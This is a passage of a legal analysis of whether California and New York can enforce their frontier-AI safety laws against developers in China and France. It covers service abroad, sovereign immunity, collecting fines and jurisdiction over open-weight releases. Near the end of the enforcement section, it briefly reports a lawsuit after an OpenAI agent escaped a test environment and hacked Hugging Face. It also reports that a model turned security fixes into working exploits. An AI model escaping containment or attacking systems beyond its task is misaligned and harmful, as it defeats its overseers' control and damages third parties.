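Two later cases show how a state law can fail if it conflicts with action the federal government has taken. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted its purchases from companies that did business in Burma. The Court held that the law undermined federal sanctions, which let the President decide how much pressure to apply. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more relevant because it concerned a disclosure law. California had required insurers operating in the state to publish details of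 policies they or their affiliates sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs claim unpaid benefits. The Court struck the law down 5–4 because it interfered with presidential agreements with Germany and other countries on settling those claims.

The Shanghai laboratory could compare SB 53's requirement for summaries of internal risk with the insurance disclosures, since both concern events abroad. It would still have to identify a federal policy that the requirement obstructs. An agreement between the United States and China with its own system for reporting AI incidents might be enough. Without one, general tension between the two countries is a weak argument against a law that treats American and Chinese companies alike.

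Conflict with the law of the laboratory's home country is a more practical problem. Chinese law restricts companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts and law enforcement agencies without official permission. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or to comply with federal or state law, but not to comply with foreign law. American judges can order a company to produce evidence even if its own country forbids it, though they normally consider the conflict first. The laboratory might then have to break one country's law to comply with the other's.

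### Delivering the lawsuit

A state must formally notify a developer of a lawsuit before a court can enter a valid judgment against it. This step, called service of process, is simple in Texas but can take many months in China. If the papers must be sent to a country that belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty, the state has to use a method the treaty allows, usually a request to that country's central authority. In China this is the Ministry of Justice, which expects a Chinese translation and can refuse a request it considers a threat to China's sovereignty or security.

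The treaty covers only "civil or commercial matters". The Ministry might object that a government's suit for a penalty is neither, even though SB 53 calls the penalty civil. If the Ministry did not reply, a judge could enter a default judgment after at least six months, provided the state had sent the papers properly and made every reasonable effort to obtain proof of delivery.

The Paris laboratory would be easier to serve. In *Water Splash v. Menon* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the treaty permits service by mail if the receiving country has not objected and the law of the court hearing the case authorizes it. France has not objected, but China has. Many lawyers think China's objection also rules out email. *Case of the Day*, a post on the international litigation blog Letters Blogatory, argues that the treaty allows email, if at all, only as a form of mail.

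A subsidiary in the United States can make it unnecessary to serve papers abroad. In *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988), a man whose parents had died in a car accident in Illinois sued the German carmaker and delivered the papers to its wholly owned American subsidiary. Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the parent's agent for receiving them, although the parent had never appointed it. The Supreme Court upheld the service because the treaty applies only when someone has to send papers abroad. In 2009 a California appeals court similarly let a plaintiff serve Yamaha's Japanese parent through its American distributor.

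If the Shanghai laboratory has a sales company in San Francisco, California should be able to serve the laboratory there. Otherwise, the Attorney General has to use the treaty. New York could avoid the treaty process by requiring foreign developers to name, in their disclosure statements, an agent in the state who can receive lawsuits.

### When a government owns the developer

The federal Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits in American courts. It covers a company if a foreign state directly owns most of its shares, or if the company is an organ of the state, as a public research academy might be. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that ownership through another company does not count. A minority stake held by a Chinese state fund would not give the Shanghai laboratory immunity.

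A state-owned developer would still lose its immunity for claims based on commercial activity connected with the United States. Selling subscriptions is commercial activity even when a state owns the seller, so the developer should not be immune from a claim that it failed to report on a model it sells to American users. It would probably be immune from a claim about a model that it uses only in its own offices in China.

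A state-owned developer might be easier to sue than a private one in one respect. The Supreme Court held in *CC/Devas v. Antrix* (2025) that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) does not itself require proof of minimum contacts once an exception to immunity applies and the plaintiff has properly served the defendant. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires that proof.

### Missouri's judgment against China

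In April 2020, Missouri sued China, its Communist Party and seven other Chinese government and scientific bodies over the COVID-19 pandemic. Judge Stephen Limbaugh dismissed the case in 2022, but an appeals court revived the allegation that China had hoarded masks, gloves and other protective equipment, according to Fortune (2025). None of the defendants responded. On 7 March 2025, Limbaugh entered a default judgment against them for about $24 billion (*Missouri v PRC*, 2025).

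Nobody contested Missouri's estimate of more than $8 billion in past and future losses, so the judge accepted it and tripled it under antitrust law. He also added 3.91% interest until the judgment is paid, according to Associated Press' *Missouri seeks federal help in pressing China for $25 billion* (2025). Without compounding, the interest comes to more than $900 million a year.

Collecting has been much harder. In November 2025, Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment through diplomatic channels to only six of the nine defendants, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). The state had served the other three by email. The post describes that service as defective and suggests that Missouri may have tacitly admitted this by leaving those three out of its request.

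Missouri's attorney general has talked of seizing Chinese-owned land and financial assets, but the blog identifies three obstacles. First, the property must belong to a defendant, which rules out a farm owned by a private Chinese company. Second, courts generally treat a state-owned company as separate from the state. Third, a defendant's own property is immune unless the defendant used it in the United States for the commercial activity behind the claim, in this case hoarding protective equipment. China probably did not use American farmland or Treasury bonds for that purpose.

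A federal court in Mississippi awarded that state more than $25 billion in a similar case in November 2025. Most of the sum came from a penalty of $1,000 for each of 20.8 million items of protective equipment, or about $20.8 billion (the blog mistakenly gives the total in millions). The FSIA bars punitive damages against a foreign state, though not against a separate agency, so the lawfulness of much of this penalty is doubtful, according to the blog. An AI developer that ignores a lawsuit under SB 53 could also face a large penalty, because the law does not say how to count violations and an absent defendant cannot contest the count.

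China eventually responded on 31 August 2026, when Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, represented by the American law firm White & Case, asked the Missouri court to cancel the judgment. They argued that the court lacked jurisdiction and had interfered in foreign affairs, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. Missouri replied that the challenge came too late. As of early December, there appears to be no ruling and no report that Missouri has collected anything.

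Missouri and three of its current and former attorneys general are now defendants too, in a defamation case that a Wuhan court accepted in November 2026. The Wuhan city government, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences want an apology and reportedly 356 billion yuan (about $53 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). Missouri probably has little in China for them to seize, but a company with offices in both countries would be more exposed to this kind of retaliation.

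Sovereign immunity, Missouri's biggest obstacle, would not protect a private developer. If the Shanghai laboratory has no government owner and keeps $5 million in a New York bank, then to collect from that account, California would not have to show that the laboratory used the money to break SB 53.

### Why a foreign court would not collect the fine

If the laboratory keeps its money in its own country, the Attorney General would have to ask a court there to enforce the judgment. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce another country's penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offense against the public rather than giving a remedy to an injured person. A fine that an Attorney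 General collects for failing to publish a safety framework fits that description, whatever the statute calls it.

California and New York have both adopted a uniform law for recognizing foreign judgments that excludes fines and penalties. A French court that refused to collect a California fine would be applying the same rule California applies to French fines.

Private judgments are easier to enforce abroad than those won by a state. In 2017 the Wuhan court now hearing the case against Missouri enforced a Los Angeles judgment in a private dispute over a share purchase. A Californian company that won damages from the Shanghai laboratory for breach of contract might therefore collect in China, while the Attorney General could not collect even a smaller fine.

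### What a state could seize in the United States

The state would have a better chance of collecting from money and property in the United States, especially money that American companies owe the developer. Apple and Google collect payments from app customers and later pass on the developer's share, and card processors do the same for subscriptions. After winning a judgment, the Attorney General could ask a court to order those companies to pay the state instead.

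| Asset | How the state could reach it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's US bank account | Order to the bank | The developer can move the money before judgment |
| Money due from an app store or card processor | Order to pay the state instead | The money must be due to the developer, not to a separate subsidiary |
| The developer's shares in a US subsidiary | Seizure and sale | They may be worth little |
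| The subsidiary's own cash | Only if a court disregards the separation between the companies | Courts seldom do so |
| US patents and trademarks | Court-ordered transfer or sale | Hard to value and sell |

Corporate structure may therefore matter more than the size of the American business. Neither AI act makes affiliates liable for a developer's fines. If the Paris laboratory's American subsidiary signs every customer contract and holds all the cash, the state could not simply take the subsidiary's money to pay the laboratory's fine. It could still try to collect the fees that the subsidiary owes its parent for using the model, or sue the subsidiary as well if it qualifies as a frontier developer.

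New York's courts are useful to creditors because many international banks operate in the state. In *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda* (2009), the state's highest court ruled that a New York court could order a bank to give a creditor share certificates held in Bermuda, because the bank had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2014, the state's highest court limited this power, holding that an order served on a bank's New York branch does not freeze accounts at its foreign branches.

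If the assets are in a third state, such as Virginia, the developer could argue that Virginia's courts do not have to enforce another state's penal judgment either. It is uncertain whether a civil penalty for breaking an AI disclosure law counts as penal for this purpose.

### The price of leaving

A foreign developer has to compare the fine with the value of its American business. The Paris laboratory earns about $2.9 million a year from subscribers in California and $1.4 million from subscribers in New York. One maximum fine in California would equal about four months of its revenue there, but only 4% of its American subscription revenue. If compliance costs about $1 million a year, complying makes sense.

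New York has more leverage on paper, since three violations could cost the laboratory $7 million, or about five years of its revenue from New Yorkers. It has less in practice because the laboratory might block New York instead of paying, and keep its customers in the other 49 states. For a developer with $1 billion in American sales, the fine would be trivial, but a state would have far more property to seize. States can therefore enforce these laws most effectively against foreign companies with substantial American businesses, and only weakly against companies that could leave without losing much.

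An unpaid judgment would also make it hard for the developer to return to the American market. California judgments generally last ten years and can be renewed, so money in a new American bank account or owed to the developer by an app store would be at risk of seizure.

The European Union addresses part of this problem in Article 54 of its AI Act, which requires a provider outside the Union to appoint a representative there before putting a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years, gives information to regulators, and must resign and tell them why if it believes the provider is breaking the rules. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

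European regulators can send their questions to the provider's representative in Europe. The representative does not guarantee the provider's fines, though, so the Union could still have trouble collecting from a company with no European assets. California and New York could also require a representative, along with a deposit or insurance policy large enough to cover a fine. A rule that applied only to foreign companies would be more vulnerable to a challenge under the Foreign Commerce Clause than one covering every developer without an office in the state.

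No state attorney general appears to have sued a foreign AI developer in 2025 or 2026. The nearest example is Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, announced in February 2025. He told DeepSeek that its platform violated the state's privacy law and demanded documents about its app from Apple and Google, which were much easier to reach.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the American developer OpenAI after one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The suit relies partly on the state's public nuisance law and asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If OpenAI disobeyed such an order, a San Francisco judge could punish it for contempt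 and reach its managers and bank accounts. Whether a laboratory in Shanghai obeyed the same order would depend on how much it wanted to keep its American customers.

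## Can a developer abroad that only publishes open weights be reached?

A foreign developer that only publishes open weights may have no American customers to lose, unlike one that sells subscriptions. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model, uploads its numerical parameters to a public website and lets anyone download them for free. Neither state can threaten its sales. Once other people have copies, the laboratory cannot withdraw the model, even if a court orders it to.

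### Which open-weight developers pass the thresholds

The best open-weight models are close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap could be larger, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *Open-weight models*, a page by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, put the overall gap at four months in May 2026 and the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October.

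SB 53 and the RAISE Act, however, use training operations and revenue rather than capability to determine which developers they cover. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training operations, mostly from a data set last updated around May 2026. The revenue column covers 2025, the year that now matters for SB 53.

| Developer | Latest estimates of training operations | More than 10^26? | More than $500 million with affiliates? |
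|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10^24; none for K3 or K3.1 Pro | Unknown for K3.1 Pro | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 4.2 × 10^24; none for V4 | Unknown for V4 | Unknown; depends on its founder's hedge fund |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B: 4.8 × 10^24 | Unknown for newer models | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7: 4.4 × 10^24; none for GLM-5 | Unknown for GLM-5 | No |
| MiniMax | None | Unknown | No |
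| Xiaomi | None | Unknown | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | Unknown for newer models | Probably not |

None of these estimates reaches the threshold. Epoch labels the four Chinese estimates "likely", its term for accurate within a factor of ten. All four models would fall short even if the true figures were ten times higher. The figure for Mistral Large 2 comes from a mid-2025 list in which Epoch found no Chinese or European model above 10^26.

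It is harder to tell whether training the newest models took more than 10^26 operations. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, reports that K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, a word or piece of a word. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens, chips or hours of computing it used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 625 billion operations per token for K3. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations in the original run. With 50 trillion tokens, it would have used about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

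Later training also counts toward the threshold. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so its total includes all the computation used to train K3. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Moonshot created more than 51 million temporary computing environments while training and testing K3, which suggests a lot of reinforcement learning. But if the original run used 50 trillion tokens, all later training would have needed more than twice as many operations as that run to bring the total to 10^26. K3.1 Pro is probably below the threshold, though nobody outside Moonshot can be sure.

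Spending estimates also suggest that smaller companies' training runs fall below 10^26 operations. Epoch estimated that MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million, with final training runs taking 22.6% (about $32 million) and 12.3% (about $27 million) of those sums. By comparison, 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million if a chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. These companies may spend much more now, and chips are getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the largest training runs would grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, Moonshot would go from K2.5's level to 10^26 in a little under two years, around the end of 2027.

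The revenue threshold also excludes companies that only give models away, since they earn little, unless their affiliates bring in enough. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's total. A fund that manages $8 billion, charges 1% a year and keeps a fifth of its profits would take in $880 million in a year with a 50% return and $80 million in a flat year. DeepSeek could therefore become a large developer, or stop being one, depending on the fund's returns.

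From January 2027, both states will look at revenue for 2026, when Mistral or Moonshot may have passed $500 million. Z.ai and MiniMax publish accounts because their shares trade in Hong Kong. Moonshot would also have to publish its revenue if it listed, but companies don't have to disclose in their accounts or prospectuses how many operations a training run took.

An Attorney General would have to prove both figures. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and former employees might have evidence about training, but most of them would be in China. A default judgment would make the figures easier to prove, because courts generally accept the factual claims in a complaint that the defendant ignores. California may change the test. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, when the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who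 is covered.

### Does a worldwide upload deploy a model in New York?

Suppose the Hangzhou laboratory passes both thresholds. Posting the weights counts as deployment under both acts, but New York must also show that the deployment took place at least partly in the state.

The laboratory would argue that it acted only in Hangzhou and that New Yorkers downloaded the files themselves. A Polish broadcaster made a similar argument in *Spanski Enterprises v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), after it streamed television episodes from Poland to American viewers without the rights to show them there. American copyright law does not apply abroad, so the court had to decide where the infringement happened. It held that the infringement happened in the United States, because the episodes appeared on American screens. A download that ends on a computer in Buffalo is similar, and the RAISE Act requires only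 that part of the deployment take place in New York.

The precedent is imperfect because the broadcaster had tools to block American viewers and failed to use them for those episodes. A developer that publishes on someone else's website may have no way to block a single state, but it can write a license that excludes one. Tencent has released models under a license that does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A clause excluding New York and California would not stop anyone there from downloading the files, but it would help the developer argue that it had not made the model available in those states.

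The choice of website also matters. Moonshot posted K3's full weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, on 27 July 2026, as 许 reports. Hugging Face is based in New York City, so New York could argue that uploading weights there makes them available to a New York company, which then copies them for everyone else. The developer would reply that Hugging Face is only a conduit and that the files may sit on servers in another state. New York has the better argument, because Hugging Face receives the model under an agreement with the developer and the act does not require the files to stay in the state. A New York court would probably find that the upload deployed the model partly in New York, even without counting downloads by New Yorkers.

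California cannot rely on Hugging Face's address in the same way. SB 53 has no territorial link, and under the middle reading, a court would ask whether the developer had made the model available to people in California. A public upload literally does that, but a judge who took the presumption against extraterritoriality seriously might still want some sign that the developer meant to reach Californians.

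### Copies that other people run

New York would need to rely on the word "operating" in section 1425 only if the model reached the state another way. For example, the laboratory might post its weights on ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, under a license that excludes New York. A third party might then copy them to another site, and a hedge fund in Manhattan might download and run them.

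Read literally, section 1425 covers this model, but that reading has odd results. The laboratory would, without knowing it, come under the act on the day the fund started its computers. Its transparency report would have been due when it deployed the model, before the model had any link to New York. The reading would also raise a serious constitutional problem, since the state would be regulating a developer solely because of what strangers had done. A court could avoid these problems by reading "operating" to mean only operation by the developer or someone acting for it.

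According to 腾讯科技, K3's weights take up about 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the fund would need more than 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Most New Yorkers who use such a model will therefore use a copy that a cloud company runs, perhaps in Virginia. Whether that copy operates in New York depends on whether the user's location counts or only the location of the chips, which is unsettled.

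Incident reporting is also awkward for open weights. The New York State Legislature's text requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its models, with no exception for copies that others run. But the 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred, and a developer that cannot see how people use its weights may learn of one from the news, if at all. Both states must also set up a way for the public to report incidents, so a host or a victim could alert officials when the developer does not.

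### Is a free download purposeful availment?

Even if a state's law covers the Hangzhou laboratory, the state's courts need specific jurisdiction, which requires that the laboratory deliberately dealt with the state. California's most relevant precedent, *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), weighs against jurisdiction. Matthew Pavlovich ran an open-source project to play DVDs on computers that use Linux. The project's website hosted a free program that broke DVD encryption. The organization that licensed the encryption sued him in California, arguing that he knew the program would harm the film industry there.

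The California Supreme Court ruled four to three for Pavlovich, who lived in Texas. The site only posted information, and nothing showed that he had aimed it at California or that anyone there had downloaded the program. Knowing that his conduct might harm Californian industries was not enough to give the state's courts jurisdiction over him.

*Pavlovich* closely resembles a suit over open weights because both involve free code on a public site and a risk of harm in California. The state could distinguish it by showing that many Californians had downloaded the model and that SB 53 regulates making models available, which the laboratory did. It could also cite *Briskin*, the more recent Ninth Circuit decision against Shopify, but a state trial judge would have to follow *Pavlovich*.

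Giving a service away does not always protect its owner from the courts of a state where people use it. In *UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov* (2020), record companies sued a Russian who ran two free websites for extracting audio from online videos. More than half a million people in Virginia had visited the sites in about a year. The Fourth Circuit held that Virginia's courts had jurisdiction, partly because he sold advertising aimed at those visitors. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a copyright case about free software for model trains, another federal appeals court recognized that people who give software away can gain users, a reputation and improvements to their code.

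The Hangzhou laboratory may gain all these things from a release. But it sells no advertising, and Hugging Face, not the laboratory, deals with the people who download the files. Under *Pavlovich*, California would probably lose if it could point only to the upload and the number of downloads.

In New York, a developer that gives everything away could defend itself by arguing that it lacks the revenue the state's long-arm statute requires. In *Penguin Group v. American Buddha* (2011), a nonprofit in the western United States had put copies of four books online for anyone to download. New York's highest court held that the publisher suffered its injury in New York, where it was based. A federal judge later dismissed the case because the statute also required the nonprofit to have substantial revenue from interstate or international commerce, and the publisher had not shown any such revenue.

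The Attorney General would have a stronger argument under the part of the statute about doing business in New York. In *Licci*, a Lebanese bank had no office in the state but repeatedly sent money through an account at a New York bank. New York's highest court held that this could count as doing business there, and the Second Circuit later found that jurisdiction also satisfied due process. A laboratory that repeatedly posts models on Hugging Face likewise uses a New York company to carry out the conduct at issue. A claim over a missing transparency report would be clearly connected to the upload.

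The laboratory would answer that it chose Hugging Face for its worldwide audience and did not care where the company was based. Federal judges in California have accepted similar arguments about American platforms. In *DFSB Kollective v. Bourne* (2012), a judge found that using accounts with Californian companies such as Facebook was not enough to give the court jurisdiction over an Australian accused of sharing Korean pop music. The judge reasoned that otherwise millions of people around the world could be sued in California. That reasoning would also protect a developer that posts its code on GitHub, which is based in San Francisco.

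Under *Licci*, New York has a stronger case than California against a developer that regularly uses Hugging Face, but no court appears to have extended *Licci* to free hosting. The developer could also avoid the argument by posting only on ModelScope and letting others copy the files to Hugging Face.

### From a bare upload to a business

Few leading developers only upload weights. Moonshot started selling access to K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and planned to release the weights by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the prices in US dollars, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The website that hosts Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* also offers paid memberships. If Moonshot had enough customers in a state, the state could sue it over those sales without having to decide whether a free download counts.

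Releasing the weights can help such a company commercially. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Open weights let other companies run the model on their own computers, so it can reach far more users than Moonshot could serve.

Some of those companies are American. For its capability tests, Epoch ran Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 through Together, both Californian companies that sell access to open models. K3's license requires a business that hosts the model for customers to have a separate commercial agreement if its corporate group earns more than $20 million in 12 months, 许 reports. The license also requires a product that uses K3 to display the model's name prominently if the product has more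 than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

A signed agreement with a Californian host would be much stronger evidence of ties to California than a download. In *Burger King v. Rudzewicz* (1985), the Supreme Court let a Florida court hear a case against a Michigan franchisee who had no office in Florida but had made a 20-year contract with Burger King, which was based in Miami. If Moonshot supplied updates to a Californian host and collected a share of its revenue, it would have a similar continuing relationship in California. A claim that Moonshot had published no transparency report for the hosted model would relate to that business. California could also seize the fees that the host owed Moonshot.

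A standard open license that anyone can accept by downloading the files is much weaker evidence. It involves no negotiation and perhaps no payment, and the developer may never learn who accepted it.

### When an American company modifies the weights

If the original developer is out of reach, a state might turn to an American company that has trained the model further. The acts count the operations in the original training run toward a *model*'s total, but a company is a frontier *developer* only if it has "used", or intends to use, 10^26 operations.

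| Chinese developer's training | American company's further training | Is the result a frontier model? | Is the American company a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^23 | Yes | Only if the original run counts as its own |
| 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Probably, since the total is 1.1 × 10^26 | Only if the original run counts as its own |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A state could argue that the original run does count, because the developer definition refers to the "technical specifications" for frontier models, and those include the counting rule. This would avoid a strange result in the middle row, where the narrower reading produces a frontier model with no frontier developer. The model passes the threshold, but neither company has used 10^26 operations.

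The narrower reading is still better. A company that downloads weights has not "used" the computing power someone else trained them with, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. If the original training run counted as the downloader's own, a hospital that made a small adjustment to a downloaded frontier model would become a frontier developer and have to report critical incidents. That would conflict with California's stated aim of sparing smaller companies.

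An American modifier that did qualify could describe its own tests and safeguards, but it might know little about the data or safety testing behind the original model. It would face fines only if its revenue also exceeded $500 million. A large developer sued under New York's act may argue that another person was responsible for a catastrophe, so the original developer and the modifier could blame each other.

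### Hosts and users

SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on frontier developers. Storing a model does not make Hugging Face a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. The same is true of a cloud company that runs an unmodified copy or a bank that uses it. If the Hangzhou laboratory ignores the law, a state cannot demand the missing safety framework from these companies.

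The daily penalty in section 1428 of New York's act probably does not apply to hosts, although it is loosely drafted. It covers "any person" who deploys or operates a covered model without a disclosure statement on file. If that included hosts, New York could charge a cloud company $365,000 a year for offering a model whose developer had never filed. But the penalty applies while "the entity fails to file a disclosure as required", and the act requires only large frontier developers to file.

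A legislature could change this, for example by barring cloud companies from selling New Yorkers access to a covered model whose developer is not on the state office's public list of filers. The companies might object that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, blocks such a rule. But in *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city law that barred rental platforms from processing bookings for unregistered homes. That law regulated the platforms' own transactions and did not require them to monitor or remove listings. A rule about selling access to models could likewise regulate only the cloud companies' own transactions. A rule that ordered Hugging Face to take down free weights would be much more vulnerable to challenge under Section 230 and the First Amendment.

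### How much the gap matters

The concern about this gap is that states regulate the companies they can reach while similarly capable models circulate with no duties attached. A user in San Francisco can choose between Claude, whose developer publishes a framework and reports incidents, and a Chinese model only three months behind it. In October 2026, Epoch reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who downloads such a model can run it without any company monitoring its use.

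The opposite view is that the gap matters little because leading developers want American business. Moonshot's paid API, memberships and licenses support this view. A developer large enough to face fines usually has American interests to protect. Alibaba, for example, has shares that trade in New York and rents out computing from data centers in the United States. It could, however, keep those businesses in separate companies from the one that trains its models. Developers that only publish open weights, have more than $500 million in revenue and have no American interests are probably rare.

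The computing threshold matters more than either argument implies. On current estimates, the laws may not cover the leading Chinese open-weight models even if Moonshot or Z.ai opened an office in San Francisco. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls many Chinese and open-model companies "compute-poor" and reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. These companies have narrowed the gap in capability but still use fewer computing operations to train their models. An American company with an equally efficient model would also be exempt from these duties, so stronger jurisdiction over foreign developers would not solve the problem.

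The competitive harm to American developers also looks small. If compliance costs about $1 million a year, it explains little of why customers choose a free model over a paid one. The loss of information is more serious, because officials would have no risk assessment for a model that many companies use. A lower threshold would help only with developers that have a reason to comply, and it would cover many more American companies.

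### Bans and federal proposals

Governments have so far responded to Chinese models mostly by restricting their use. Texas Governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and Governor Hochul did the same in New York in February. These bans avoid the problem of jurisdiction because a state is giving orders to its own employees. They also avoid most objections under the dormant Commerce Clause, which gives states more freedom when they act as buyers than when they regulate a market. However, the bans do not stop private companies in either state from running DeepSeek's weights.

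Italy tried to regulate DeepSeek directly. In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked the company how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights.

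Some proposals in Congress would go further. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar most federal agencies from using AI made by companies in China and certain other countries. A bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Critics warned that it could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime. Neither bill would require a foreign developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident.

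Congress has already acted against a foreign developer through American companies. A 2024 law prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), relying on the government's concern that China could collect data about Americans. A similar law could require Hugging Face and cloud companies to stop distributing particular weights, but Congress would need a different justification, because an American company can run downloaded weights on its own computers without sending data to China.
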